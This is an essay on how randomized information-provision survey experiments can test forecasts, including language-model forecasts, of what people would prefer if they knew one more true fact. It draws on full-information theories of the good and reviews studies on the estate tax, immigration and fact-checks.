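# Randomized information experiments as tests of predicted idealized preferences

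## Idealized preferences and the one step that can be tested

An idealized preference is what a person would prefer under specified better conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. Some moral philosophers hold that such preferences settle what is good for a person. Their accounts are called full-information theories, and Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among the philosophers who developed or endorsed one. These theories respond to the fact that people often want things because they are mistaken about them. In Sobel's example, a woman is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would do her no good, and what she would want if she knew better seems a more promising guide to what is good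 for her.

No one is fully informed, but people get closer when they learn something, and they sometimes change their minds as a result. In an information-provision experiment, survey researchers give a true fact to randomly chosen participants, then compare their later beliefs and preferences with those of the other participants. This makes it possible to test a forecast, from a statistician or a language model, of what people would want if they knew that fact. It is much harder to say how much evidence a correct forecast provides about what people would want if they knew everything relevant and reasoned without error.

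### Three versions of the idealized person

Brandt set out his version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He calls a desire rational if it would survive, or would arise from, a procedure he named cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational if it could not survive the procedure. No therapist is needed. A person confronts the desire with relevant available information by repeatedly calling that information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Only facts and logic may influence the result. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes Brandt's list of what the procedure must exclude: the prestige of any other person, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Brandt accepts that a desire learned so early and so firmly that no information would dislodge it counts as rational, though he admits this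 may be surprising. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, because it counts as rational the desire of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers well.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about A's own body, psychology, history and circumstances, and about the laws that govern them. The resulting person, A+, has "complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his environment" and makes no mistakes in fitting means to ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, A+ has no wish for more information because he already has all of it, while A might benefit from much more. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that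 he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

A third version comes from writing on artificial intelligence. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a future superintelligent system should act on what humanity would wish if people "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The system should act only where different people's idealized wishes agree strongly enough, and should leave options open where they do not.

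The conditions overlap less than the common label suggests.

| Condition | Brandt | Railton | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Relevant information that is available | Full information about oneself and one's circumstances | Knowing more, including the facts one has wrong |
| Reasoning | Exposure to logic as well as facts | Unlimited cognitive powers, flawless means-end reasoning | Thinking faster, which also covers thinking smarter |
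| Imagination | Repeated, vivid representation | Unlimited imaginative powers | No separate condition |
| Reflection | Nothing beyond the confrontation itself | A judgment about what to want in A's place | Becoming more the person one wishes to be; a say over which desires count |
| Other people | No influence from prestige | No condition | Growing up together |

A survey can supply a little of the first row and almost nothing from the others.

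### Why there is no answer key

Nobody will ever meet A+, because no human being could hold the information or have the powers that A+ has. Sobel notes a common complaint against these theories, that one could not know much about what so highly idealized an agent would want. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a person's volition, his word for what they would want under the better conditions. It can't be read directly, so somebody has to build a procedure that works it out. A procedure can be described as doing this and still fail to do it, as in his example of replacing a man with a potted plant and reading the man's wishes from the movement of its leaves.

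If a language model is asked what a particular voter would want with complete information and perfect reasoning, it will return a fluent paragraph, and a second model may return a different one. Neither answer can be checked, because there is no record of what the idealized voter would choose. Showing the answers to the actual voter does not help much either. Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by their distance from the present self. At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the result. At medium distance, they would agree only after extended education and argument. At long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible. If the true answer is far from the voter's present self, then whether the voter finds a simulated answer sensible or absurd is little evidence of whether it is correct.

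In *Position*, a paper on what AI developers should train their systems to aim at, Kazeev and Phan (2026) discuss asking people directly, "what would you prefer if this belief turned out to be false?" They consider this a genuine but partial improvement on collecting immediate reactions, because respondents' existing views can distort their answers. People who have actually learned that the belief is false don't have to guess what they would prefer in that case.

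### One fact at a time

In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred lacks a single fact. He wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Learning this would change Fred so little that people skip the reasoning and just say he wants box B. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence but has to specify the code for a safe AI. This Fred would need to learn whole disciplines and new skills, answer moral questions he does not know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. That would take years of education, and his answers would probably depend on how those years went.

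Some notation keeps the two cases apart. Let x stand for the state of a person: the beliefs, preferences, abilities and habits of attention that bear on what the person will want. Let i be a true fact, and let F(x, i) be the state the person ends up in after starting from x and learning i. Write P(x) for the preferences of a person in state x. A one-step idealization is the move from x to F(x, i), where i is one relevant fact or one short set of facts, and the idealized preference for that step is P(F(x, i)). With a second fact the state becomes F(F(x, i₁), i₂), and in general

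x₀ = x, xₙ = F(xₙ₋₁, iₙ).

Full idealization is a very long sequence of this sort that also includes changes other than learning facts, such as thinking faster, gaining a stronger imagination, or growing into the person one wished to be. If G stands for any such change, part of the path might be F(G(F(x, i₁)), i₂). A partial idealization is a change that meets some but not all of the ideal conditions, and a single application of F is the smallest one worth studying.

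The single F is also the one that researchers can test. The average of P(F(x, i)) − P(x) over a group of people is the average treatment effect of learning the fact, which researchers can estimate by randomly assigning who learns it. They can't observe the difference for one person, because nobody can both know and not know a fact at the same time.

F depends on how i is presented as well as on its content. A participant who reads a sentence once on a screen, on the way to the next question, gets the information Brandt requires but hardly the vividness and repetition. If the screen credits a respected institution, some of the change in preference may come from the institution's prestige, an influence Brandt wanted to exclude. So a survey's F only approximates his procedure, even in its one-fact version. F fits Railton's account rather better. Railton asks what A+ would want for A, and when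 the two differ by one fact, what the informed person wants is usually close to what that person would want for the uninformed self.

Railton suggests in a footnote that small steps might add up. People think there are fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change if a few beliefs changed. For example, if Lonnie were told what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change of belief can come about through many limited ones. If their order makes no difference to the result, Railton writes, whatever supports the claims about limited changes might support an extrapolation "all the way to A+". He calls this a big "if". He also notes that beliefs and desires seem to vary together, so that people who come to share beliefs tend to want more similar things. A general theory of how they vary together could instead be used to work out A's interests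 without imagining A+. Railton had no such theory and no experiments. He offered both ideas only as the beginning of an answer to the doubt about whether A+ has definite desires.

### What a fact can change

Suppose a voter, Marta, opposes an inheritance tax. She believes that it falls on nearly every family and forces people to sell their parents' homes. She then learns that only one estate in five hundred in her country owes anything.

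Her estimate of how many estates pay is a belief. Her opposition to the tax is a derived preference, because she holds it on the grounds that the tax gets in the way of something else she cares about. Her desire that ordinary families keep their homes may be a basic preference, one she holds for its own sake. In an early formulation that Sennett reproduces, Brandt's test for a basic preference is whether the desire would persist if she put out of mind every thought about the probable consequences of getting what she wants. Her opposition to the tax would fail that test.

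A toy calculation shows how a survey can fail to distinguish the two kinds of preference. Suppose Marta's support for the tax is the sum, over the ends she cares about, of how much she cares about each end (w) times how far she believes the tax serves it (b). She gives family homes a weight of 3 and well-funded schools a weight of 1. At first she believes that the tax harms homes (b = −1) and helps schools (b = +1), so her support is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2. After she learns who pays, her belief about homes goes to 0 and her support rises to +1, but what she cares about for its own sake has not changed. If she had instead kept the false belief and stopped caring about family homes, her support would be 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1, which is also +1. A researcher who asks only whether she favours the tax will record the same change from opposition to support in both cases.

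In most information experiments, the first reading is more likely. The facts concern who pays, how much, how many and with what result, all of which bear on whether a policy serves an end. The outcomes measured are usually opinions about policies, which for most people are derived preferences. Participants also get little exposure to the facts. Brandt thought that facts could extinguish basic desires, but he had in mind repeated and vivid exposure to them.

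The philosophers' own examples also concern means to existing ends. Fred wanted the diamond all along, and the box was a means to it, while Lonnie wanted to settle his stomach. Sobel considers the suggestion that information about the means to a person's existing ends differs from information that reshapes those ends. Much of the dispute about full-information theories concerns the second kind. Brandt's definitions of rational and irrational desire are about intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Sennett guesses that Brandt chose these because they should resist change the most, so a method that works on them will also work on other desires. The reverse doesn't follow, because opinions about taxes are an easier test, and a method or forecaster that does well on them may still fail on intrinsic desires.

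### Is the informed self a good judge?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why we should correct a person's desires if those desires are what make things good for that person. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, but desires would have no such independent standard to match. This doubt applies to correcting a desire with one fact as much as with a million. Sobel replies that a desire formed on a false picture is not really for its object as it is. Marta, for example, opposes a tax that takes homes from ordinary families, but no such tax is on offer. Anyone who accepts Sobel's reply can count her single step as an improvement.

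Other objections depend on the requirement that the judge be fully informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable because such a judge must know what every possible life would be like from the inside. His later summary gives the example of first kisses. After many of them, a judge can no longer experience one as somebody who had never kissed anyone would. By 2009 Sobel nevertheless judged informed-desire accounts the most plausible available. The pseudonymous writer gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs Sobel's argument as a choice between two kinds of judge. One lives the lives in sequence and brings to each the knowledge gained in earlier ones. The other forgets each life before starting the next, but may then reach conflicting verdicts and need a rule for combining them. gwern would avoid the problem by dropping the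 premise that the judge must never err.

Little of this applies to Marta, because she can understand who pays a tax without living another life, though facts about what an experience is like would be different. A small part of the problem remains. Once she knows who pays, she cannot go back to answering as someone who doesn't, so she can never compare her informed and uninformed states from outside both.

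In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati challenges both the coherence of the informed self, whom she calls the Ideal Advisor, and that self's authority over the actual person. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, illustrates the coherence objection with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either one fully, a normal person already has to be a certain sort of person. An Advisor able to appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no settled personality from which to prefer one. Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved such a being impossible, and he points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require full information. Rosati herself speaks favourably of a person who is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The coherence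 objection does not apply to Marta, because she can learn who pays a tax without becoming a different person.

The objection about authority does have some force. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that the Advisor may care about different things. For example, someone who freely points out friends' faults may lack the empathy an Advisor would need to understand the friends' discomfort, and so may be unmoved by the Advisor's wishes. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related charge of Rosati's by counting a person's ideals as part of their motivational system. Marta normally cares about the same things after reading the fact as before, and her earlier self would probably accept the new answer on hearing the reason for it, which is what Yudkowsky means by short distance. But if the fact came with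 a photograph of a crumbling classroom, and she changed her answer out of a pity she does not ordinarily feel, her earlier self could fairly wonder why the later one should speak for her.

Railton's own worry about measurement applies fully even when people are given only a single fact. He writes that giving someone the information that idealization requires "may perturb his psychology in ways that alter the phenomenon we wish to observe", and adds that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect the preferences one then reports. Marta might warm to the tax because she learned who pays it, or because a survey made her think about taxes for five minutes. To tell these effects apart, researchers need other people who think about taxes for the same five minutes without being told who pays.

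## How an information-provision experiment works

Suppose researchers ask 2,000 people like Marta how many estates owe inheritance tax. They tell a randomly chosen half the true figure, then ask everyone what they think of the tax. Because the split was random, the two groups were alike on average beforehand in age, income, politics and anything else that might affect their opinions. Comparing people who already knew the figure with people who didn't would be less informative, since those who follow tax policy probably differ from everyone else in other ways too.

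Economists have run many information-provision experiments, on subjects from immigration to house prices. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) sets out good practice for each stage of an experiment.

### From the first question to the follow-up

Researchers usually begin by asking participants for their own estimate of the fact, which economists call the prior belief. Haaland and colleagues see advantages in asking about quantities with a known true value, such as the share of income that goes to the top 1 percent. Asking whether inequality is "high" works less well because people use that word differently. Priors also show whether each participant's estimate is too high or too low. Someone who thinks 40 percent of estates pay the estate tax and someone who thinks none do should move in opposite directions on hearing the truth, and these changes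 can cancel out in an overall average. Asking how confident participants are separates those who firmly hold a false belief from those who were guessing.

Paying people for accurate answers can help on political subjects. Payment shrinks the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' estimates of the unemployment rate, so some unpaid answers probably expressed party loyalty. But payment also tempts people to look up the answer.

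Settele (2022), in *How Do Beliefs About the Gender Wage Gap Affect the Demand for Public Policy?*, carried out nearly every stage of the design with 4,065 Americans. Participants first estimated how much a 45-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree who works 40 hours a week earns for every $100 earned by a man of the same age, education and hours. About half of them could earn $2 if their estimate was within $2 of an official figure.

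Next, some participants receive the fact. The text should be short and neutral, perhaps with a chart that puts the participant's estimate beside the true figure. If researchers can choose among several true figures, a more surprising one can change people's beliefs more, but people are less likely to find it credible.

The control group may receive no information (a passive control) or a different fact (an active control). Vilfort and Zhang (2023) explain in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* that a passive control measures the effect of telling people something compared with telling them nothing, while an active control measures the effect of telling them one thing compared with another. A passive control is the natural choice for a one-step idealization, because the idealization compares knowing the fact with not knowing it.

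An active control still has advantages. Receiving a fact can hold people's attention, make them feel more certain, or annoy them by showing that they were wrong. If both groups receive a fact, both are exposed to these effects, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from what the facts were. But sometimes only one true figure exists, and the researchers would have to deceive the second group. Settele used both kinds of control. One group learned that the woman earns $74, according to the American Community Survey, and another that she earns $94, according to the Current Population Survey. A third group received no figure.

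After that, the researchers ask about the fact again, or about something closely related, to see how far beliefs have moved. A simple model of the change is

new belief = prior + α × (fact − prior),

where α is the learning rate. It is 0 for someone who ignores the fact and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. People in the control group may also drift towards the truth when they answer a second time, because they think harder or correct a typing error, so researchers count only the extra movement in the treated group. The learning rates that Haaland and colleagues collected run from 0 to 0.88. One of the low ones, 0.08, comes from students who learned what graduates in various subjects earn and then predicted their own earnings. A low rate is reasonable there, since a student may have good grounds for expecting to differ from the average.

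Most researchers then ask participants to state their preference on a scale, and some add a choice with real consequences. Settele's participants could sign a petition to the White House for either stricter or looser rules on reporting pay by gender. They could also promise part of a $300 lottery prize, if they won it, to an organization that lobbies for women at work.

Finally, some researchers survey the same people again, usually one to eight weeks later. A longer wait is a harder test of whether a change lasts, but more participants drop out. Beliefs usually move back toward where they started. In one experiment on the size of the US public debt, the learning rate was 0.62 at first and 0.21 four weeks later. The follow-up has to measure beliefs as well as preferences, because a policy opinion can revert for different reasons. A participant who has forgotten the fact is no longer informed,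 so the later opinion doesn't show what an informed person wants. If the participant still remembers the fact, the first opinion may have been a passing reaction.

### What else could move the answers

Participants may work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Researchers can make this less likely with neutral wording, anonymous answers, and choices that cost money. They can also run a follow-up disguised as an unrelated survey. Participants get a generic invitation and a new consent form, then answer questions about themselves and other subjects before the ones the researchers are studying. Settele did this about two weeks after the main survey and found that the changes in policy views had lasted.

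Researchers can also measure the problem directly by telling some participants which answer they expect and seeing how far those participants' answers shift. Haaland and colleagues report only moderate shifts in the studies they review, but still recommend precautions, particularly on sensitive subjects where people may want to please the researchers.

Thinking about the subject can also change answers, an effect known as priming. Asking everyone for a prior estimate makes the control group think about the subject too. Researchers can also check whether people whose estimates were further from the truth changed their opinions more, as they should if the fact itself caused the change. There is no obvious reason why a mere reminder of the subject would produce that pattern. A follow-up weeks later also helps, since priming wears off quickly.

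Numerical anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. A participant who reads "10 percent" and then answers "12 percent" may have learned something, or may just have the number 10 in mind. To find out, researchers can show some participants an irrelevant number and see whether it has the same effect. They can also ask about the belief in words or on a different scale, or ask again some weeks later. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, use anchoring itself to study how beliefs affect decisions. That may be a good method, but it would not count as idealization, because a person whose estimate follows an anchor has not learned a fact.

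Inattention usually pulls the estimated effect towards zero, because people who skip the fact answer much as they would have in the control group. Haaland and colleagues recommend several simple attention checks, such as asking participants to enter "turquoise" as their favourite colour and explaining why the check is there. Researchers should run these checks before showing the fact. If the fact affects who keeps paying attention, dropping people who fail a later check may leave the groups no longer comparable.

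The same guide suggests using open-ended questions to catch automated respondents, but that advice may be out of date. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an artificial respondent and concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that such warnings overstate the case. One of these researchers works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found they were not yet doing so, and two Prolific employees helped write that study. The problem is especially important when testing a language model's forecasts, because if other language models filled in the questionnaires, the model's forecasts could score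 well by matching their answers.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a town plans new bus lanes that will remove 10 percent of its parking spaces. Researchers tell a random half of their participants this figure, then ask everyone what share of the spaces they think the lanes will remove and how much they support the plan on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Control group | Told the fact | Difference |
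|---|---|---|---|
| Mean belief about spaces lost (truth: 10%) | 29 | 16 | −13 |
| Mean support for the plan | 50 | 54 | +4 |

Telling people the figure raised support by 4 points. But the people who heard it still overestimate the loss by 6 percentage points on average, because some skimmed the text or didn't believe it. So the 4 points are the effect of being told the figure, which may differ from the effect of fully believing it. A simple estimate divides the 4-point change in support by the 13-point change in average belief, which gives about 0.31 points of support for each percentage point. Full correction would move the average belief by 19 points, from 29 to 10, so by this estimate it would raise support by 19 × 4/13, or about 5.8 points.

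This is an extrapolation, even though it concerns a single fact, because it assumes that each further point of correction has the same effect as the ones before. Perhaps residents object only if more than a fifth of the spaces are removed. Then lowering someone's estimate from 16 to 10 would add nothing, and the effect could stay near 4.

The true figure could also be higher than 5.8. Suppose half the residents believe the fact completely and go from 29 to 10, while the other half only go from 29 to 22. The average is still 16. If the first half gain 0.2 points of support for each point of correction and the second half gain 0.6, average support rises by (0.2 × 19 + 0.6 × 7)/2 = 4, as in the table. If everyone believed the fact completely, it would rise by (0.2 × 19 + 0.6 × 19)/2 = 7.6.

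There is some reason to expect this pattern. A resident who parks in the centre every day has probably already looked into the plan, holds a firm estimate, and won't change it because of one sentence in a survey. A resident who rarely drives may accept the new figure at once and care little about it. Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, points out that the usual methods give the most weight to people whose beliefs move most. A reanalysis of six published experiments that weighted everyone equally found larger average effects in five of them. The effect was more than twice as large in two experiments and about two-thirds larger in Settele's. The sixth result went the other way, but its estimates were too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

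Anyone who predicts the result therefore has to say whether they are predicting the effect of telling people the fact or the effect of their believing it. A forecast of 6 points would be 2 points too high for the effect of telling people, but would almost exactly match the simple estimate of the effect of full correction.

Chance differences between the groups also make the estimated effect uncertain. If individual support scores have a standard deviation of 25 and there are n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between groups is 25 × √(2/n). With 1,000 people per group, this is about 1.1 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from about 1.8 to 6.2. With 100 per group, the standard error is about 3.5, and the interval runs from about −2.9 to 10.9. The estimate for full correction is less certain than the estimated effect at the same group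 size. With 1,000 per group, its interval runs from about 2.6 to 9.0, even if the 13-point change in belief is treated as exact.

The larger experiment is good evidence against forecasts of no effect and of 10 points, but it cannot distinguish a forecast of 3 from a forecast of 5. The smaller one cannot even distinguish 0 from 10. Even a forecast equal to the true effect would typically miss the measured effect by 3.5 points in the smaller experiment.

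The same noise limits how accurate forecasts can appear across many experiments. If the true effects vary between experiments with a standard deviation of 3 points, perfect forecasts would have a correlation of about 0.94 with the measured effects when each experiment has 1,000 people per group, but only about 0.65 when each has 100. A forecaster's correlation of 0.6 would therefore be close to the best possible for the smaller experiments, but would look mediocre for the larger ones.

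Selective publication makes small experiments more misleading. With 100 people per group, the estimated effect must reach about 6.9 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, someone who correctly predicted a 4-point effect will seem to have underestimated it in every published study that found an increase.

Haaland and colleagues advise researchers to have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 15 percent of a standard deviation, which takes about 700 people per group. If 30 percent are likely to drop out before a follow-up, the experiment should start with 1,000 per group. Experiments need to detect effects this small because information typically changes attitudes and behaviour much less than it changes beliefs, and often has no detectable effect on attitudes or behaviour. In the bus-lane example, 4 points is 16 percent of a standard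 deviation, so 700 people per group would be about enough to show that the fact had some effect. To have the same chance of ruling out a forecast that is 2 points off, the researchers would need about 2,450 people per group.

### When learning a fact counts as idealization

A campaign manager could run the same experiment to find out which sentence wins the most support. The result counts as a one-step idealization only if the fact is true, the participant understands it, and it is relevant to something the participant cares about. The experimenter also must not have chosen it because it pushes opinion one way.

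Giving participants a true statement isn't quite enough to ensure that they become better informed, because they draw further conclusions from what they read. For example, participants who receive information about inflation also revise their expectations of economic growth. Economists call this cross-learning and treat it as a complication, because they can no longer attribute the effect to a change in one belief. It is less of a problem for idealization, since drawing sound conclusions from a fact is part of becoming better informed. But if the conclusions are false, the participant may end up with as many mistaken beliefs as before.

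Whether information is relevant depends on the participant's own ends. Marta might turn against a tax after hearing that a politician she dislikes supports it, but that gives her no reason to think the tax harms families or helps schools. Understanding the information takes more than repeating a number, so researchers could ask Marta whether a neighbour with an ordinary house would owe the tax. She can't answer that just by remembering "one in five hundred".

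The condition about picking facts is the hardest to apply. A fact fails it when someone picks that fact because it moves people and leaves out others that matter as much. Moving people isn't enough to fail, since nearly every relevant fact favours one side. Learning who pays the tax raised Marta's support from −2 to +1. Suppose she also wrongly believed that the tax helps schools, when none of the money goes to them. If she learned only this, her support would fall to 3 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −3. If she learned both facts, it would be 0. A supporter of the tax would tell her only who pays, and an opponent would tell her only where the money goes. Both facts are true and relevant, and she would understand them, but they would move her in opposite directions.

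Settele's two wage figures are a real case of this kind. Both are official estimates for the same group of workers, but they come from surveys with different samples and procedures, such as how they record very high incomes. Settele gave the figures to separate groups to push their beliefs in opposite directions. Support for stricter equal-pay laws was about a tenth of a standard deviation higher among people who saw $74 than among those who saw $94. One-sided facts suit this experiment because its aim was to learn how beliefs about the wage gap affect policy views.

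Both treatments, though, are doubtful steps towards an informed preference. The $74 figure comes from the American Community Survey, is relevant to equal-pay laws and is easy to understand, but a participant who concludes that women like this earn $74 is now more confident of a number that another official survey contradicts. Participants also attributed the change in their estimates mostly to discrimination. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from discrimination, because it holds age, education and hours constant but not occupation or industry.

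A better step would give people both figures and explain why they differ. No group in the experiment received this, and averaging the responses of the $74 and $94 groups would not show its effect, because people who see two conflicting official figures may trust neither. A forecaster who correctly predicted the difference between Settele's groups would show skill at predicting how people respond to information. That would be weaker evidence of skill at predicting what people would want if they knew what the two surveys show together.

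People tend to look for information that already interests them, so letting participants choose their own facts would not make the selection neutral. In *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, participants first said which information they wanted to see. The researchers then showed some of them information they had not chosen, to measure responses to facts people would normally pass over. A similar method could guard against selection by researchers. Supporters and opponents of a policy would each list the facts they consider most important, and each participant would see a randomly chosen fact from these lists.

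Researchers can also check directly for one-sidedness by giving one group the fact alone and another group the same fact with the strongest true point on the other side. If support rises by 4 points in the first group but not at all in the second, the increase depended on the first group not hearing the opposing point.

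## What single facts do to preferences

Many Americans share Marta's mistake. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, cite a survey in which 49 percent of respondents thought that most families have to pay the US estate tax. About one estate in a thousand paid it when the researchers ran their own experiments. Telling people this changed their opinion of the tax a great deal, but giving them a lot of information about inequality hardly changed their opinions of other policies, which is the more common result.

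### The estate tax and other policies

Kuziemko and colleagues recruited about 4,000 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half of them entered their household income and learned how many households earned more, and what their own income would have been if everyone had shared equally in economic growth since 1980. They also saw a chart showing faster growth in periods when top tax rates were high. The last slide gave the share of estates that pay the estate tax, beside a picture of a mansion. The control group went straight to the survey questions.

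The researchers chose information they expected to change people's views, so this package was not a neutral step towards being better informed. Its chart also shows a raw correlation, which is weak evidence about what taxes do to growth. Yet most policy opinions moved surprisingly little. The share of people who called inequality a very serious problem rose by 10 percentage points, from 29 percent. Support for higher taxes on millionaires rose by only 5 points, from 74 percent, and support for a higher minimum wage by 3 points, from 69 percent. Support for food stamps and for the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, did not rise significantly. But support for raising the estate tax rose by 36 points, from 17 percent.

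A second experiment, with 1,777 new participants, dealt with the estate tax alone. One group saw the original slide, with the mansion and a remark about levelling the playing field. Another group read four dry sentences about who pays. The slide raised support by 29 points and the sentences raised it by 11. Participants also picked, from seven options, the share of people who die owing the tax. In the control group 12 percent got it right, compared with 44 percent of those who saw the slide and 50 percent of those who read the sentences. Slightly more people learned the fact from the sentences than from the slide, but the sentences had less than half the effect on support. Most of the slide's effect probably came from something other than knowing who pays, so 11 points is the better estimate for this one-step idealization. That is still larger than the whole package's effect on support for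 any other policy. Because half of the people who read the sentences did not pick the right answer, the effect of believing the fact may be larger than 11 points.

Kuziemko and colleagues think the estate tax is unusual because people are so wrong about it. People know much more about other policies. In one poll, 73 percent of Americans could identify the minimum wage, and participants in a pilot study guessed that people in the top tax bracket pay an average of 29 percent of their income in tax, when the true average was 26 percent. But correcting a large error doesn't always change preferences. Kuklinski and colleagues (2003), whose experiment they cite, corrected wildly mistaken beliefs about who receives welfare and found no effect on people's preferences.

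The estate-tax fact also differs from most of the package because it describes the policy, while the facts about incomes describe a problem that policies might solve. In the toy calculation for Marta, support for a tax depended on how well she thought it served her ends. Someone can learn that inequality is worse than they thought and still see no reason to support a programme they expect the government to mismanage. About nine in ten participants agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their largest contributors. In another experiment, questions that brought such complaints to mind lowered support for food stamps, public housing and aid to the poor by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 4. The questions had no effect on support for the minimum wage, which employers pay.

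Kuziemko and colleagues also asked people to work out a monthly budget for a poor family. This made them more concerned about poverty but hardly changed their opinions of policies. When the researchers added slides on how food stamps and the minimum wage help such a family, support rose for both policies and for public housing. No group saw the slides without the budget, so the slides alone may have caused the whole increase. If instead the budget and the slides worked only in combination, the effect of learning two things can't be found by adding up their separate effects.

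### Immigration

Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in their country, and people with higher estimates tend to be more hostile to immigration. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested whether the estimates cause the hostility. In seven experiments over 11 years, they gave some people the true share, typically telling them that about 12 of every 100 people in the United States were born elsewhere. Sides reports on the politics site Good Authority that in one experiment, people who saw the figure lowered their estimates by 6 points, and those who guessed first and were then corrected lowered theirs by 11. But attitudes to immigration did not change consistently.

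The effect was not consistent across surveys. In a working paper with the same title, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) reported four of these surveys in detail, using a scale from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). Compared with people who only guessed, those who received the true figure scored 0.24 higher in 2006 and 0.29 lower in 2008. In 2010 they scored 0.23 higher in one survey and 0.04 higher in another. The first three differences are statistically significant, but the 2008 difference has the opposite sign to the other two, so anyone who had run only that survey would have concluded that the fact makes people more welcoming. Pooling the two 2010 surveys gives 0.10 with a standard error of 0.07, which is compatible with no effect. People with the most exaggerated guesses did not react differently from people who had guessed about right.

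In *Does Information Change Attitudes Towards Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal gave people five statistics: the shares of the population who are immigrants and undocumented immigrants, and immigrants' rates of unemployment, imprisonment and inability to speak English. Among 1,193 Americans, those who saw the statistics were less likely to think that immigrants commit more crime than citizens, are more often unemployed or are slow to learn English. These changes were more than half as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Support for admitting more legal immigrants rose by 0.13 standard deviations, but opinions on green cards, deportation and legalization did not change, and neither did an index of all the policy questions. A second experiment with 802 people gave similar results, except that donations to a pro-immigrant charity rose by 36 percent.

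The effect differed by party. When Grigorieff and colleagues pooled both samples, Republicans became more favourable on every main group of outcomes, including policy. They also started with more negative views, so they had more room to move and more to learn from the figures.

In *Labor Market Concerns and Support for Immigration*, Haaland and Roth (2019) gave half of a sample of 3,130 Americans research evidence about the Mariel boatlift, a sudden wave of Cuban migration that enlarged Miami's low-skilled workforce by 20 percent in 1980. The evidence, which came from Card (1990) according to the plan they registered in 2017, was that the boatlift had not harmed wages or employment. Reading it raised support for low-skilled immigration by 0.14 standard deviations, about a quarter of the gap between the parties. Participants could also sign a real petition to raise or lower the yearly limit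 on visas for seasonal workers, and their signatures changed in the same direction as their opinions.

The most likely explanation for the different results is that jobs are a reason for opposing immigration, while the number of immigrants alone usually isn't. In survey data that Haaland and Roth cite, 57 percent of people who oppose immigration agree that immigrants take jobs from Americans, compared with 23 percent of those who support it. Someone who opposes immigration because of jobs has no reason to change their mind on learning that there are 12 immigrants per hundred people rather than 28. Their opposition could even grow stronger, because they would now blame the same number of lost jobs on fewer immigrants. Sides suggests that the causation may run the other way, with people forming an attitude for other reasons and then producing an estimate that fits it. In that case, correcting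 the estimate would not change the attitude.

This explanation rests on comparing experiments that used different samples, years and questions. It also doesn't fit the results of Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*. That experiment corrected Americans' beliefs about how much welfare Mexican immigrants use, which is a fact about consequences and the subject of a common complaint, but the correction had little effect on attitudes. The Mariel evidence is also limited as a way of informing people, because it concerns one city after one event. A reader who learns what happened in Miami and concludes that immigration never lowers anyone's wages may be wrong about other places.

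### Candidates and lightbulbs

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed people fact-checks of misleading claims that Donald Trump made in a convention speech and a debate (*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, 2019). People's beliefs became more accurate, even among his supporters, but their attitudes towards him did not measurably change. Reason magazine quotes the researchers acknowledging two limits, that they tested no fact-check of Hillary Clinton and that Trump was so well known for exaggerating that his supporters may already have had a response prepared.

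Supporters may have had good reason not to change their preference. A voter can prefer a candidate because of taxes, judges, party and dislike of the opponent, and one false claim about something else doesn't affect any of these reasons. It does bear on the candidate's honesty, but a voter who already assumed that he exaggerates learns little from another example. A forecaster who expected the correction to reduce support for Trump would have correctly predicted what people learned but misjudged what their preference depended on.

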